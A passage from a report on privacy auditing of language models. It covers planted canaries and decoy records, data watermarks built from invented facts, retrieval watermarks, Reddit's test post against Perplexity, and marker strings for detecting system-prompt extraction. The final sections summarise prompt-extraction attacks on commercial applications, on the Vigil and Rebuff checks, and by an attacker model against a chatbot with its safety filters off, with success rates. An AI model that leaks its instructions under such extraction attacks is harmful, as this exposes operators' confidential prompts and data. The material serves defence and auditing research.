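The models memorised less at nearly every number of copies when the same texts were planted in a larger corpus of 500 billion tokens, so memorisation depends on how often a text occurs relative to everything else. This relationship holds within one experimental set-up but doesn't give a universal threshold. An average planted text was about 100 tokens long, so 16 copies made up less than two parts in 100 million of the smaller corpus. In the medical experiment, a single copy made up about one part in 7,000.

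Memorisation also depended on when the texts appeared in training. Wei and colleagues trained several models with 1 billion parameters and inserted the texts during only one part of the run. When they inserted the texts in the first quarter, snapshots taken during training showed that the model had memorised them and then forgotten them, and the finished model showed no memorisation. Inserting the texts in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them over the whole run.

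Both effects make records used in fine-tuning more likely to leak, because those records come last and go into a small collection. They also affect where in training a decoy should go. If Maren's record enters at the start and the real patients' records enter at the end, her record will make the model look safer than it is.

The 8-billion-parameter models memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter ones at the same number of copies. These models shared a design and a training corpus, so this is better evidence about the effect of size than the comparison of Qwen with gpt-oss. However, Wei and colleagues' models are small by current standards, and 500 billion tokens is a small amount of training data.

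A model may also retain one fact about a person but not another. Memorisation followed a different pattern for email addresses, occupations and random identifiers, so testing for Maren's patient number doesn't reliably show whether the model has memorised her address. The number of copies at which memorisation appears also depends on the test. For passages from Wikipedia, the model's probabilities showed clear memorisation at 4 copies, but the model only began to reproduce the passages word for word at 16.

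### Copies that do not match

Zhao and colleagues cite work by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) on the "mosaic memory" of language models, which found that approximate copies also cause memorisation. This makes it harder to count the copies of a record.

Wei and colleagues tested a stronger version of this by training on several paraphrases of each fabricated biography, written by a language model, instead of exact copies. The personal details were still recoverable. With many copies, the larger model was better at answering from the name alone than the one trained on identical text. They attribute this to the model learning the fact itself from varied wording, rather than mostly learning one text. Paraphrasing would also suit someone who plants an invented fact as a data watermark to test whether others have used their text.

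A real patient's details might appear in a referral letter, three appointment notes and an invoice, all worded differently. A program that deletes exact duplicates would leave all five in place. If the clinic plants Maren's record only once, the test will understate the risk to that patient.

Planted chats leaked less obviously. At 64 copies and with its best prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model could match a persona's description to the correct username from ten options 34 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It did little better than chance when matching a username to a persona.

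### When the prompt gives the answer away

Some apparent leaks are good guesses. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used real, rather than planted, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from a public collection of web text. They prompted three multilingual models trained on that collection with the 100 tokens before each address or number and checked whether the models produced it. The largest model produced 527 email addresses and 118 phone numbers, or 1.08 and 0.23 per cent of those tried.

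They then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt:

cue overlap = length of the longest stretch shared by prompt and answer / length of the answer

Suppose the prompt contains the fax number 555 0147 and the answer is the phone number 555 0148. The two numbers share the first six of their seven digits, so the overlap is 0.86. Luo and colleagues use slightly different versions of this measure for emails and phone numbers.

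The email addresses that the largest model got right had an average overlap of 0.90, against 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18, and many of the correct answers involved a fax number or a neighbouring extension. When Luo and colleagues counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, almost no correct answers remained.

Asking models for a named person's email address gave similar results. About 80 per cent of the correct addresses were at common public domains, especially Gmail, and most followed patterns like firstname.surname. Models also gave high probabilities to addresses outside their training data when the cues were this strong. A model that guesses maren.tolliverquist at Gmail has therefore leaked nothing, even if a real address matches.

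Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the privacy risk, which is convincing for guessable details. But excluding the easy cases also excludes any address that a model had memorised and could also have guessed, so the low rates are a lower bound. Their models were also fairly old, with at most 13 billion parameters, and they did not study fine-tuning, where the medical experiment found the most leakage. The results do not undermine the experiments with planted values, because coined medicines and random identifiers have no overlap with the rest of a record that would help a model guess them.

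A smaller cue remains in the medical experiment, because the question-based probe includes the medicine's first letter. The untrained model gets the same letter, so comparing it with the trained model removes part of the letter's effect. But a model that had learned the 100 coined medicine names without connecting any of them to a patient could still use the letter to narrow them down to about four. Asking the same question about a different patient would show whether the patient's name affects the answer. A clinic should run the same check on Maren, and choose an email address for her that nobody could derive from her name.

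### Strange canaries and ordinary ones

Zhao and colleagues made their canaries look like the surrounding records, so the canaries are a better guide to what happens to a typical patient's record. Auditors who want to know the worst case often plant the strangest text they can, because a model cannot guess a strange record from general knowledge and has to store the details.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, found that the strangest text is often not the most likely to leak. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on the Enron emails. For each kind of canary, they planted 3,000 examples and held back another 3,000 for comparison. Some canaries were random tokens, some were real emails, and others were similar to decoy records, made from a template that gave a fabricated person a random name,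 age, address, degree, job and phone number.

Their own proposal was to have a language model write business emails at a high temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks unlikely words. At a temperature of 0.8, the emails read normally. At 2, they start sensibly but become incoherent, and at 3 they are mostly nonsense in a mixture of writing systems.

Mitchell and colleagues tested membership inference, which is determining whether a given text was in the training data, by measuring how much fine-tuning raised each canary's probability. The high-temperature emails were the easiest to detect, while random tokens were surprisingly hard to detect with fewer than 30 copies. To test reconstruction, they supplied the first 50 tokens and asked for the next 10. Emails generated at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 leaked most, ahead of the random tokens, the real emails and the fabricated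 people.

The reason seems to be that LoRA's added weights can store only a limited amount. The researchers varied the number of added weights in a smaller version of Gemma. With the fewest, the model memorised the normal-looking emails best. As the number increased, it best memorised emails generated at temperature 1.5, and then those at temperature 2. It memorised the random tokens as well as the high-temperature emails only when the researchers trained all the weights.

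Whether a model passes an audit can therefore depend on the choice of canary. Mitchell and colleagues trained the small model on one copy of each canary, with far too little differentially private noise for a meaningful guarantee. They treated leakage as concerning if a test could catch 75 per cent of the planted texts while wrongly flagging 25 per cent of the others. Only emails written by the language model met that threshold, so an auditor who had planted only the fabricated people would have found no concerning leakage.

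The template may be part of the problem, because the records of all 3,000 fabricated people share most of their wording and differ only in the filled-in details. Decoy records made from a fixed template would have the same weakness if the test scores the whole text. The exposure test avoids this by scoring only the random field.

### From the model to the text it writes

Some organisations keep a fine-tuned model to themselves and release only artificial records it generates. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether canaries can still be detected from such text. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on film reviews, news articles or pairs of sentences, and had it write a new collection of the same kind. They then tried to tell from that collection alone which canaries had been in the training data. Their canaries were passages of 30 or 50 words and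 contained no invented people.

The results are given as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted text (a canary) scores higher than a randomly chosen text that stayed out of training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. With 12 copies of each canary, the best scores from the generated text were 0.74 for film reviews, 0.68 for news and 0.77 for sentence pairs. A test that used the model's probabilities on the same canaries scored 0.91, 0.99 and nearly 1, respectively.

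The score of 0.77 came from unusual passages that carried a special label used for nothing else. Similar passages with ordinary labels scored only 0.53.

In these experiments, searching the generated text for a canary would have failed to show whether the model had been trained on it. Meeus and colleagues generated about 685,000 words of film reviews and looked for fragments of each 50-word canary. On average, 4.9 of a canary's four-word sequences turned up if it had been in the training data, and 4.1 if it hadn't. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared in either case. The best test counted how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred, used the counts to estimate each canary's probability, and compared that estimate with estimates based on text from four reference models. It matched a test of the model itself only when the canaries were repeated 8 to 16 times as often in the training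 data.

Stranger canaries were easier to detect in the model. Past a certain point, however, they became harder to detect in the generated text, and the score there eventually fell to chance. The model had memorised the strange passages, but a request for a normal film review did not prompt it to produce them.

Meeus and colleagues designed canaries with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending, so that the model might write something like the opening and then drift towards the memorised ending. With 16 copies, the best of these scored 0.760 for film reviews, compared with 0.741 for wholly ordinary passages and 0.673 for wholly unusual ones. For news, the figures in the same order were 0.716, 0.676 and 0.692.

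These gains are small and disappear when false alarms have to be rare. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the mixed design detected at most 6.9 per cent of the planted film reviews, while wholly ordinary passages reached 10.1 per cent. For news, wholly unusual passages did best. A decoy record with plausible details and one odd fact at the end roughly follows the recommended design, but that alone is unlikely to help much.

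Differential privacy with ε = 8 removed what signal there was, lowering all three scores to between 0.48 and 0.52. The generated film reviews were still just as useful for training a program to recognise positive and negative opinions.

Mitchell and colleagues found a much more sensitive test for generated text. They fine-tuned a second model on 100,000 emails written by the first, then tested the second model for the canaries planted in the first model's training data. The canaries' faint influences on thousands of emails add up in the second model's weights. For canary emails written at temperature 2 and planted ten times, the test detected 33 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for counting word pairs. The word-pair test would have been stronger with reference models, which they did not use. The second model could also complete some of the planted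 emails, although it was fine-tuned only on the first model's output. With three copies instead of ten, the new test detected at most 2.8 per cent of the canaries, not far above the 1 per cent expected from guessing.

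## Can planted fictions show that someone else used your data?

A clinic that tests its own model knows what went into the training data. If it suspects that someone else has trained a model on its records, it can only observe how that model behaves, and the developer may deny using the records. The clinic then needs evidence that would persuade a judge, including the test's false positive rate, because a positive result proves little if the test often flags models that were not trained on the records.

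Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that ordinary membership inference cannot establish this rate for a large commercial model. Measuring it directly would require retraining the model many times without the disputed text and counting how often the test still gave a positive result. An outsider doesn't have the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the retraining. Planted fictions avoid this problem if the owner chose their details at random and planted them before the stranger took the data.

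### Why real documents make weak evidence

Suppose a newspaper finds that a model has a low loss on one of the newspaper's articles. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts each token on average, and it falls as perplexity falls. To judge whether the loss is suspiciously low, the newspaper could compare it with the loss on articles published after the model's training ended. But those articles describe later events, so their loss may be higher even if the model never trained on the newspaper's article.

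Choosing articles from just before and just after the training cut-off removes most of that difference. But developers' stated cut-off dates can be wrong, and a scraper may have last visited the newspaper a year before the cut-off. In that case, the test would find nothing, even if the model had trained on the whole archive up to that visit.

Even well-matched comparison documents can give the wrong false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues imagine a document that happens to get a low loss from half of all models that were not trained on it, while every comparison document gets a high loss. The true false positive rate is 50 per cent, but the rate estimated from the comparison documents is zero.

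Another proposal compares a published text with its unpublished drafts, but published versions are usually more polished, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan pages, but not on any text from the novels, would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability.

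### What the random draw adds

A random canary that nobody reads avoids these problems. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a publisher adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. It could hide the identifier in the page's code, where scrapers would collect it but readers wouldn't see it. The publisher can then use the rank test from *The Secret Sharer* and accuse the developer only if the planted identifier ranks in, say, the top 1 per cent of all possible identifiers. That limits the false positive rate to 1 per cent, however the developer trained the model, as long as the training didn't depend on which identifier the publisher drew. The guarantee can fail if other websites copy the identifier.

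The same idea can improve the comparison with drafts. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes *STAMP*, a method that compares a model's perplexity on the released version of a dataset and on rephrasings the owner kept private. If the owner chooses at random which version to release, the private ones become a fair comparison, although other people may still quote the released wording.

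Planted fictions can't help with text that was taken before the owner planted them. For such text, Zhang and colleagues accept extraction of a long passage as evidence. If the owner tries 1,000 prompts and each has a billion equally plausible continuations, the chance that a model not trained on the owner's data would reproduce the owner's text for any of them is about one in a million. Real continuations are not equally plausible, so this estimate is rough, and it works badly for text that is predictable or widely quoted.

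### An invented pie

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, built a data watermark from an invented fact. They planted a fictitious dish and its attributes:

1. They asked a language model for a plausible but non-existent name and got "Heritage Pie".
2. They chose four attributes: country, protein, vegetable and fruit. For each, a language model listed 50 real possibilities.
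3. They drew one value from each list, which gave Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya.
4. Another language model wrote many different documents about the pie, all giving the same four facts.
5. After training a model on a corpus with these documents in it, they measured its loss on a plain statement of the facts and on 1,000 control statements with other randomly drawn values, such as France and turkey.

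The score is

z = (loss on the true fact − mean loss on the controls) / standard deviation of the control losses

A strongly negative z means that the model assigns the planted combination a much higher probability than the alternatives. Cui and colleagues set the threshold at −1.7, and a model that wasn't trained on the planted data would score below that about 5 per cent of the time. Such a model may well associate pies with France, but the random draw keeps that from biasing the test.

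A 5 per cent threshold is common in research but lenient for an accusation. An owner who tested 20 models that had not used the data would, on average, make one false accusation.

Cui and colleagues trained small models with 160 million parameters from scratch on 100 million tokens of mostly ordinary text. With 256 or more pie documents, z passed the threshold at every document length they tried, although these documents made up less than 0.1 per cent of the corpus. Longer documents needed fewer insertions to reach the threshold, and facts with more attributes gave a stronger signal. Whether the pie text was a separate document or part of another one made little difference.

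The signal weakened as the corpus grew to a billion tokens, which is tiny by commercial standards. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent would be ten billion tokens of planted text. But larger models probably require a smaller share. In *Hubble*, a larger model memorised fabricated biographies that made up a far smaller share of its corpus. Cui and colleagues also found stronger memorisation in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at least up to 256 documents. Neither study shows how many documents a current commercial model would need.

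For a more realistic test, they took OLMo-7B, an open model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 100 million tokens plus 1,000 pie documents. The score was −5.4. This setting favours the watermark because the documents came at the end of training, when *Hubble* found memorisation strongest. On a normal curve, −5.4 corresponds to about 1 chance in 26 million, but 1,000 controls cannot by themselves support a p-value below 1 in 1,001. The four lists allow 6.25 million combinations, so an owner could score more of them to get stronger evidence.

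### Asking a closed model about the pie

An outsider who sees only a model's answers cannot calculate a loss, but can ask which country Heritage Pie comes from.

Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned their OLMo model on trivia questions to see whether later training would erase what it had learned about the pie. The score weakened only from −5.4 to −4.6. They then asked the model about each of the four attributes 100 times, and on average 76.5 per cent of the answers contained the planted value. If the model had always missed one attribute, the average could not have exceeded 75 per cent, so it must have given the planted value for each attribute at least some of the time.

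They compared this accuracy with how the same answers would have scored if other randomly drawn attributes had been correct, and reported a z of 15.78. Converting that z to a probability with a normal curve overstates the evidence, because 100 answers from one model are not independent. A model that was not trained on the planted records but always names the same country has a 1 in 50 chance of matching the planted one, however often the owner asks. Its chance of matching all four attributes is about 1 in 6 million, a limit set by the size of the lists. The questions also used the same format as the trivia questions in the fine-tuning, which probably made the planted facts easier to recall.

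### Random strings and copyright traps

An owner could plant something simpler. In 2024, Johnny Wei and two colleagues proposed adding random strings to documents, and Meeus and colleagues proposed "copyright traps", long passages repeated many times in the owner's text. Random strings fit the rank test well because the owner can list every string that might have been drawn. Zhang and colleagues note that the work on copyright traps did not use a rank test or show how to limit the false positive rate. An owner could add a rank test by drawing the passage at random from a set.

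Exact repetition helps a model memorise a watermark, but it also makes the watermark easier to remove, because developers routinely delete repeated text from their training data. Cui and colleagues planted each kind of watermark in 10 million tokens of text and ran three filters over it. One removed long word-for-word overlaps between documents, another looked for pairs of documents with a similarity above 0.8, and they designed the third to find watermarks.

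| | Random string | Repeated passage | Invented pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they planted | 10 copies of 10 characters | 25 copies of 100 tokens | 25 different documents of 100 tokens |
| Exact-match filter | Survived | About half removed | Survived |
| Highest similarity between two documents | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Filter designed to find watermarks | Detected | Detected | Survived |

The random strings survived ordinary deduplication because they were too short to count as repeated text. The pie documents survived because they shared almost no wording, and their longest common phrase was "The Heritage Pie is a". A short random string may therefore be good enough against a developer who is only cleaning data, but the pie documents have a clearer advantage against one who is trying to hide the source.

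However, the filter test used only 25 pie documents, while the main training experiment needed up to 256 in a corpus ten times as large. With more documents about one pie, two of them are more likely to be too similar.

The comparison is better evidence of which watermarks survive than of which ones models memorise, because Cui and colleagues chose the number of copies of each watermark from earlier results and did not train models on all three side by side. In their experiments, repeating one pie document word for word gave a stronger signal than writing varied ones, but the difference shrank as the number of documents grew. They also cite a finding that models lose random strings more easily than natural-language facts during later training. If so, random strings may be better suited to testing a model straight after pretraining than to testing a finished chatbot.

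### What changes if the fiction is a person?

Cui and colleagues list people among the possible subjects, but the examples they report are a food, a garment, an artwork and a building. Their method should work for Maren in principle, with her birthplace, occupation and allergy replacing the pie's ingredients. The closest evidence comes from the fabricated biographies in *Hubble*, whose details were much harder to recover from a name alone.

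A person's attributes are also harder to draw fairly. A name suggests a nationality and a likely range of birth years. If the clinic chooses a birthplace that suits Maren's name, a model without access to the clinic's data may guess it from the name. Drawing the birthplace at random keeps the test valid, but some draws will produce an odd combination of name and birthplace. The clinic could keep the two consistent and test only details that the name doesn't suggest, such as the allergy or patient number.

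Another difficulty is that a patient normally has only one record, perhaps with a few letters and appointment notes, whereas a website can publish hundreds of articles about a pie. If a thief trains a large model on a stolen patient file, Maren's few documents may leave no detectable trace. Planting many decoy patients and combining their results would help, provided that the clinic drew the patients' details independently and decided in advance how to combine the results. A closed model may also refuse to give a private person's address or medical details, although it would answer the same kind of question about a dessert.

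False information about a person can also do more harm. Cui and colleagues suggest hiding their documents in web pages so that ordinary visitors never see them, and argue that only unauthorised scrapers would receive the false data. But the scrapers' customers may receive it as well. A chatbot user who is told that Heritage Pie comes from Argentina suffers little harm, but a false medical history could do more serious harm to a real person with the same name as the invented patient.

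### Documents in a stranger's retrieval store

A stranger may also put stolen documents in a retrieval store without training on them. Detection is then easier in one respect, because the application places the relevant document in the model's context. A large store doesn't dilute a document as a large training corpus does, as long as the search still finds it.

*WARD* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2024) planted a pattern of word choices by having a language model rephrase each of the owner's articles. Before the model chose each token, a secret key and the preceding text determined which quarter of its vocabulary counted as "green", and the program raised the scores of those tokens. The rephrased article reads normally but contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

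The owner asks the suspect application one ordinary question about each article and counts the green tokens in all the answers together. If the answers contain T tokens, of which g are green, then

z = (g − 0.25T) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × T)

*Ward* sets the threshold for an accusation at a z of 4, which a system that had not used the data should reach about once in 30,000 tests. A single answer of 400 tokens would need almost 34 per cent green tokens to reach that threshold, while a hundred such answers together would need only about 25.9 per cent. The pattern can therefore still be detected over many answers, even if it becomes very faint when the application's model rewrites the articles.

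Jovanović and colleagues tested this on fictional news articles. In the harder version, four language models each wrote an article about the same events, so that a store without the owner's article could still contain the same facts. The researchers protected 200 articles and built retrieval systems around three language models, some with instructions not to repeat sources word for word. *Ward* gave the right verdict every time and never needed more than 80 questions to do so.

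The innocent systems never triggered an accusation in 60 runs, and their lowest p-value was 0.0014. Sixty runs are far too few to check a false positive rate of 1 in 30,000, so that figure comes from the mathematics of the watermark. It holds only if the owner writes questions without the watermark and counts repeated phrases only once. When the researchers wrote their questions from the watermarked versions of the articles, false positives rose sharply because the questions carried the pattern into the answers.

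A simpler method was to ask a system questions that the owner thought only the protected article could answer. It was perfect when each fact appeared in only one article, but when four articles covered the same events, it regularly flagged systems that had not used the protected one. This is a good reason to plant a fiction rather than rely on a real fact, since nobody else should have an article about an invented event or patient.

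*Ward* suits articles better than personal records. A language model can phrase a news story in many ways, but it can't vary a patient number or date of birth, so a short record has little room for a watermark. A clinic would also be unwise to let a language model rephrase real medical notes. It could instead leave the real records alone and add a few watermarked canaries, such as long case histories of invented patients. The clinic would then ask the application only about those histories, so the result would depend on whether the stranger had copied them and the application retrieved them.

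### An invented fact and a word pattern together

Thorough rewriting can remove the word pattern while keeping the facts. In *Who Stole Your Data?*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) therefore inserted facts that fit each document's subject but were not already in its text, then applied a word-choice watermark like *Ward*'s. A program wrote questions that were meant to be answerable only from the inserted facts. The method flags unauthorized use if either the facts or the word pattern passes its threshold.

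When a system rewrote retrieved documents completely, *Ward* detected none of ten thefts with three of the four language models tested, and four of ten with the fourth. The two-layer method detected all 40. When a system screened out suspicious documents, the inserted facts alone detected only four to eight of ten thefts, but the word pattern made up for this. Liu and colleagues tested rewriting and screening separately, so the results do not show what would happen if a thief used both.

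Accusing when either test passes also increases the risk of a false accusation. If each test has a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, the combined rate could be as high as 1 per cent. At fixed thresholds, combining the tests can reduce only missed thefts, although Liu and colleagues describe it as reducing both kinds of error. None of the innocent systems in their main comparison triggered an accusation.

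A deeper problem with the fact test is that the owner has no reliable way to set its threshold for a stranger's application. The questions were supposed to be unanswerable without the inserted facts, but a system without the stolen documents still answered 53 per cent of them. A system with the documents answered 88 per cent, just above the threshold of 86 per cent. Setting such a threshold requires knowing how often the application would answer without the documents, and the owner has no copy without them to test. Zhang and colleagues identified the same gap in membership inference.

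Drawing the planted value at random would close much of the gap. If the clinic draws Maren's allergy from a list of 50 and counts only that exact answer, a system that never used the clinic's data has at most a 1 in 50 chance of matching it in a single guess, even if it answers every question confidently. With ten decoy patients whose allergies are drawn independently, guessing all ten correctly would be practically impossible.

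### Reddit's test post

In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity, whose "answer engine" searches the web and writes replies with links, and three companies that Reddit accuses of scraping. The lawsuit cites a forum post that Reddit planted, though Reddit's account of the post mentions no invented person. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Copyrighted Posts*, Reddit alleges that the post "could only be crawled by Google's search engine" and was not available anywhere else online. Reddit alleges that Perplexity's answers contained it within hours. In the complaint, Reddit (2025) compares the post to marked bills used to trace a bank robber.

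The speed suggests retrieval rather than training, since a company would be unlikely to train and release a model on a new post within hours. The rest of the inference depends on whether Google's crawler was the only one that could reach the post. If it was, the text must have passed through Google. The post's appearance doesn't by itself show which company collected it. Reddit alleges that Perplexity, its co-defendants or both scraped it from Google's results.

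In its public replies, Perplexity mostly defended its use of Reddit's content without addressing the test post. According to Search Engine Journal, the company said that it summarises Reddit discussions and cites the threads, and distinguished this from training models on the posts. In Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*, a spokesperson promises to defend users' access to "public knowledge". The company also called the suit a "show of force" in Reddit's negotiations with Google and OpenAI.

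Even if the post proves where the text came from, it doesn't settle whether taking it was unlawful. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) objects that the companies allegedly scraped Google, which is not a party to the case, and that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts. The test post supports the first objection, because it was meant to show that the text came through Google.

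Reddit relies partly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. In July 2026, a federal court dismissed Google's claims under that law against SerpApi, one of the companies Reddit is suing. Southern (2026), in *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*, reports the court's view that scraping public search results is not circumvention merely because Google tries to block scrapers. Masnick notes that the judge left Google free to file again.

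Reddit has done better so far. On 31 July 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss its case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Cammarota (2026), in *Reddit contro Perplexity AI, la causa sullo scraping dei contenuti prosegue*, reports that the judge dismissed two secondary claims. At that stage a judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not test the evidence about the post.

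## Does a marker in the system prompt reveal prompt extraction?

A marker in the system prompt reveals an extraction only if the model copies it along with the instructions, and the model often leaves it out. In a test of two open-source tools, the default settings missed at least 99 per cent of successful extractions. Adding an instruction about the marker raised detection to about 72 per cent.

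### From planting the marker to blocking the answer

Vigil and Rebuff, two open-source packages that screen the messages going into and out of a language model, both offer a marker check, which works as follows:

1. When a conversation starts, the program generates a random string of digits and letters. The default length is 16 characters in Vigil and 8 in Rebuff.
2. It wraps the string in punctuation and puts it in front of the system prompt.
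3. It searches each of the model's answers for the string.
4. If it finds the string, it raises an alarm, and the application can block the answer or just log it.

Every conversation gets a new string, so a clinic that records which string went to which conversation can trace a stolen prompt found online to a single conversation.

Blocking the answer keeps the prompt from the user, but it may show an attacker that something in the answer triggered a check. Logging the leak without blocking the answer hides the check, but the user still receives the prompt. Both packages can also add the user's message to a collection of known attacks, which helps them recognise similar messages later.

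Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the start of a marker could reach the screen before the model has written the rest. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes CanaryRAG, a defence for retrieval stores. CanaryRAG searches each new stretch of text together with the previous one, so it also finds a marker split between the two.

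### How easily do system prompts leak?

Most public applications leak their system prompts. For *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues sent extraction requests to 1,200 applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms. Between 81 and 93.5 per cent of the applications on each platform leaked their prompts. The researchers counted a leak if the developer confirmed it, or if at least 7 of 10 attempts gave consistent content and two reviewers agreed that it came from the prompt.

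About 52 per cent of the leaking applications had instructions to keep the prompt secret. Of the leaked prompts, 2.9 per cent contained real personal data, such as the developer's name, phone number or home address.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher rate. A coding agent questioned 41 commercial models, and all 41 were counted as successful extractions. But an extraction counted as successful if repeated attempts gave similar descriptions of the instructions, and only one model, Grok, produced the actual text. Another 29 per cent paraphrased it in detail. The remaining 68 per cent gave little more than the model's identity and generic guidelines, which a model might produce without any system prompt. A search for an exact marker could have detected the extraction from Grok, but probably few of the others.

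Zheng and colleagues also tested four models with system prompts they had written themselves. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the similarity between the real prompt and the recovered one by only 6 per cent on average. A long description of known attacks reduced it by 18.4 per cent.

An extracted prompt can be nearly complete and still lack the marker. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) attacked 11 earlier models with up to 105 queries per prompt. Depending on the model, they recovered at least 90 per cent of the tokens in 68 to 95 per cent of the prompts, but recovered every sentence word for word in only 43 to 74 per cent.

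Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, found that an older attack recovered less as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and even less when the application showed only the final answer. Their method does better by rebuilding the prompt one section at a time from a template. Such a reconstruction could capture what the instructions do without including a random marker string.

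### Eleven thousand extractions and almost no alarms

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested the marker checks in Vigil and Rebuff. They built a chatbot on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and let it list and read documents. The chatbot's system prompt was a few lines long, and the marker was a random string.

They wrote extraction requests in 11 classes, ranging from plain requests to combinations of up to four techniques, and kept 1,000 requests per class that had extracted the prompt. They also collected 1,000 harmless messages. Since all 11,000 extraction requests had already worked on this chatbot, if the check didn't raise an alarm on one of them, it had usually missed a leak.

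| Check | Where the marker was | Extractions detected, by class |
|---|---|---|
| Vigil, default | Before the instructions | 0% |
| Vigil, modified | Between two sentences of the instructions | 0% |
| Rebuff, default | Before the instructions | 0–1% |
| Rebuff, modified | After the instructions, with a rule for when to repeat it | 41–94% |

The modified version of Rebuff instructed the model to treat the string as a secret and include it only if someone asked for the system prompt. On average across the 11 classes, this version detected 72 per cent of the extractions and missed about 3,100.

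The marker did worst on plain requests (41 per cent) and plain requests with altered spelling (42 per cent), and best on a class that combined two ways of pressing the model to comply (94 per cent). Perhaps the model prints its whole prompt when pressed harder. The low rate for plain requests is a practical problem, because a curious user is likely to try one first.

The added rule also seems to have caused some false alarms. Gakh and Bahsi give no separate false positive rate for the marker check, but their rates for combinations of checks suggest that it flagged between 6 and 16 of the 1,000 harmless messages.

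Besides the marker, Vigil and Rebuff use other checks, which mostly examine the user's message for signs of an attack. With all its checks running, Vigil caught 83.8 per cent of the extraction requests without flagging any harmless message, and the marker contributed nothing to that result. Rebuff, with the modified marker check and some other adjustments, caught 98.1 per cent and flagged 3.4 per cent of the harmless messages.

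### Why the model leaves the marker out

Gakh and Bahsi think the model doesn't treat the string as part of its instructions. When a user asks for the instructions, the model can answer with the meaningful text and leave out the random characters in front of it.

Vigil's punctuation probably made the problem worse. When the researchers questioned the model by hand, it seemed to treat the characters around the string like the symbols that mark comments in code, and it ignored the text between them. Rebuff uses different punctuation, and moving its string between two sentences did produce detections, but only a few. This explanation fits the results, but it comes from informal questioning of one model.

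The added rule solves the problem by giving the string a meaning and telling the model when to repeat it. The check then depends on the model obeying this rule just when a user has persuaded it to disregard other instructions from the operator. Often the user wants the whole prompt, which includes the marker, so the model can follow both the rule and the user's request. The two can conflict when the user wants only part of the prompt or wants it in another form.

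Yang and colleagues offer a possible reason such rules fail. In three small open models, they studied attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. In successful extractions, the models gave less weight to the instruction forbidding disclosure and more to the user's message, starting with the first token of the answer. A rule about a marker might lose influence in the same way, but Yang and colleagues did not test one.

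The 72 per cent figure may not hold for other models. When Gakh and Bahsi sent the same 11,000 requests to two other models, only about 2 per cent still extracted the prompt from GPT-4o and about 19 per cent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that reveals its prompt less often might also handle the marker differently when it does reveal it, so a clinic should repeat the test whenever it changes its model.

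Another option is to search each answer for sentences from the system prompt. Gakh and Bahsi point out that this takes more computation than looking for one short string, but it still works when the model leaves the marker out.

### A filter with no recorded leaks

The strongest claim for searching the output comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Swept AI and the University of Michigan. The researchers gave a chatbot a system prompt with three invented secrets: an authentication token, a database access code and an escalation code. These are closer to random strings than to an invented person. A second language model acted as the attacker, sending ten messages per round and rewriting the most successful ones for the next round. Both models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters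 switched off.

The researchers compared nine set-ups. One had no defence, and several relied on instructions, such as rules against revealing credentials or a statement that the system prompt outranks the user. Every set-up that relied on instructions alone eventually leaked all or nearly all of the secrets, the first after 49 rounds and the last after 277. A filter on incoming messages failed after 39 rounds.

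The output filter blocked any answer that contained a piece of the system prompt. Neither the filter alone nor the filter combined with all the other defences leaked in 500 rounds. The researchers repeated the test three times for each set-up and again found no leaks. When they removed the filter from the combined set-up, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, though none of the leaks was severe.

The absence of leaks is only limited evidence that the prompt stayed secret, because the filter was designed to block the same text that the scoring program looked for. The scoring program counted only three things as leaks: one of the secrets, the chatbot's name, or at least seven consecutive words of the prompt. The result shows that the filter worked as designed, but a reworded or encoded secret would have passed both the filter and the scoring program. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and add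 that they did not test attacks that build up over several messages.

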